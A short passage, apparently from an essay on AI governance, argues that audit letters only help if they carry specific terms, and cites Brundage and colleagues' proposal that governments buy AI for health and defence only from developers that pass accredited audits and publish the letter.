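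These advantages depend on the letter's specific lines, and a developer that writes its own terms has an incentive to choose boilerplate instead, which it could publish next month and call independent validation. Someone with power over the developer would have to insist on the specific lines. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments begin with their own purchases and refuse to buy AI for uses such as health and defence unless the developer has passed an audit of a stated scope and level by an accredited auditor. A government that did this could also require the developer to publish the letter.
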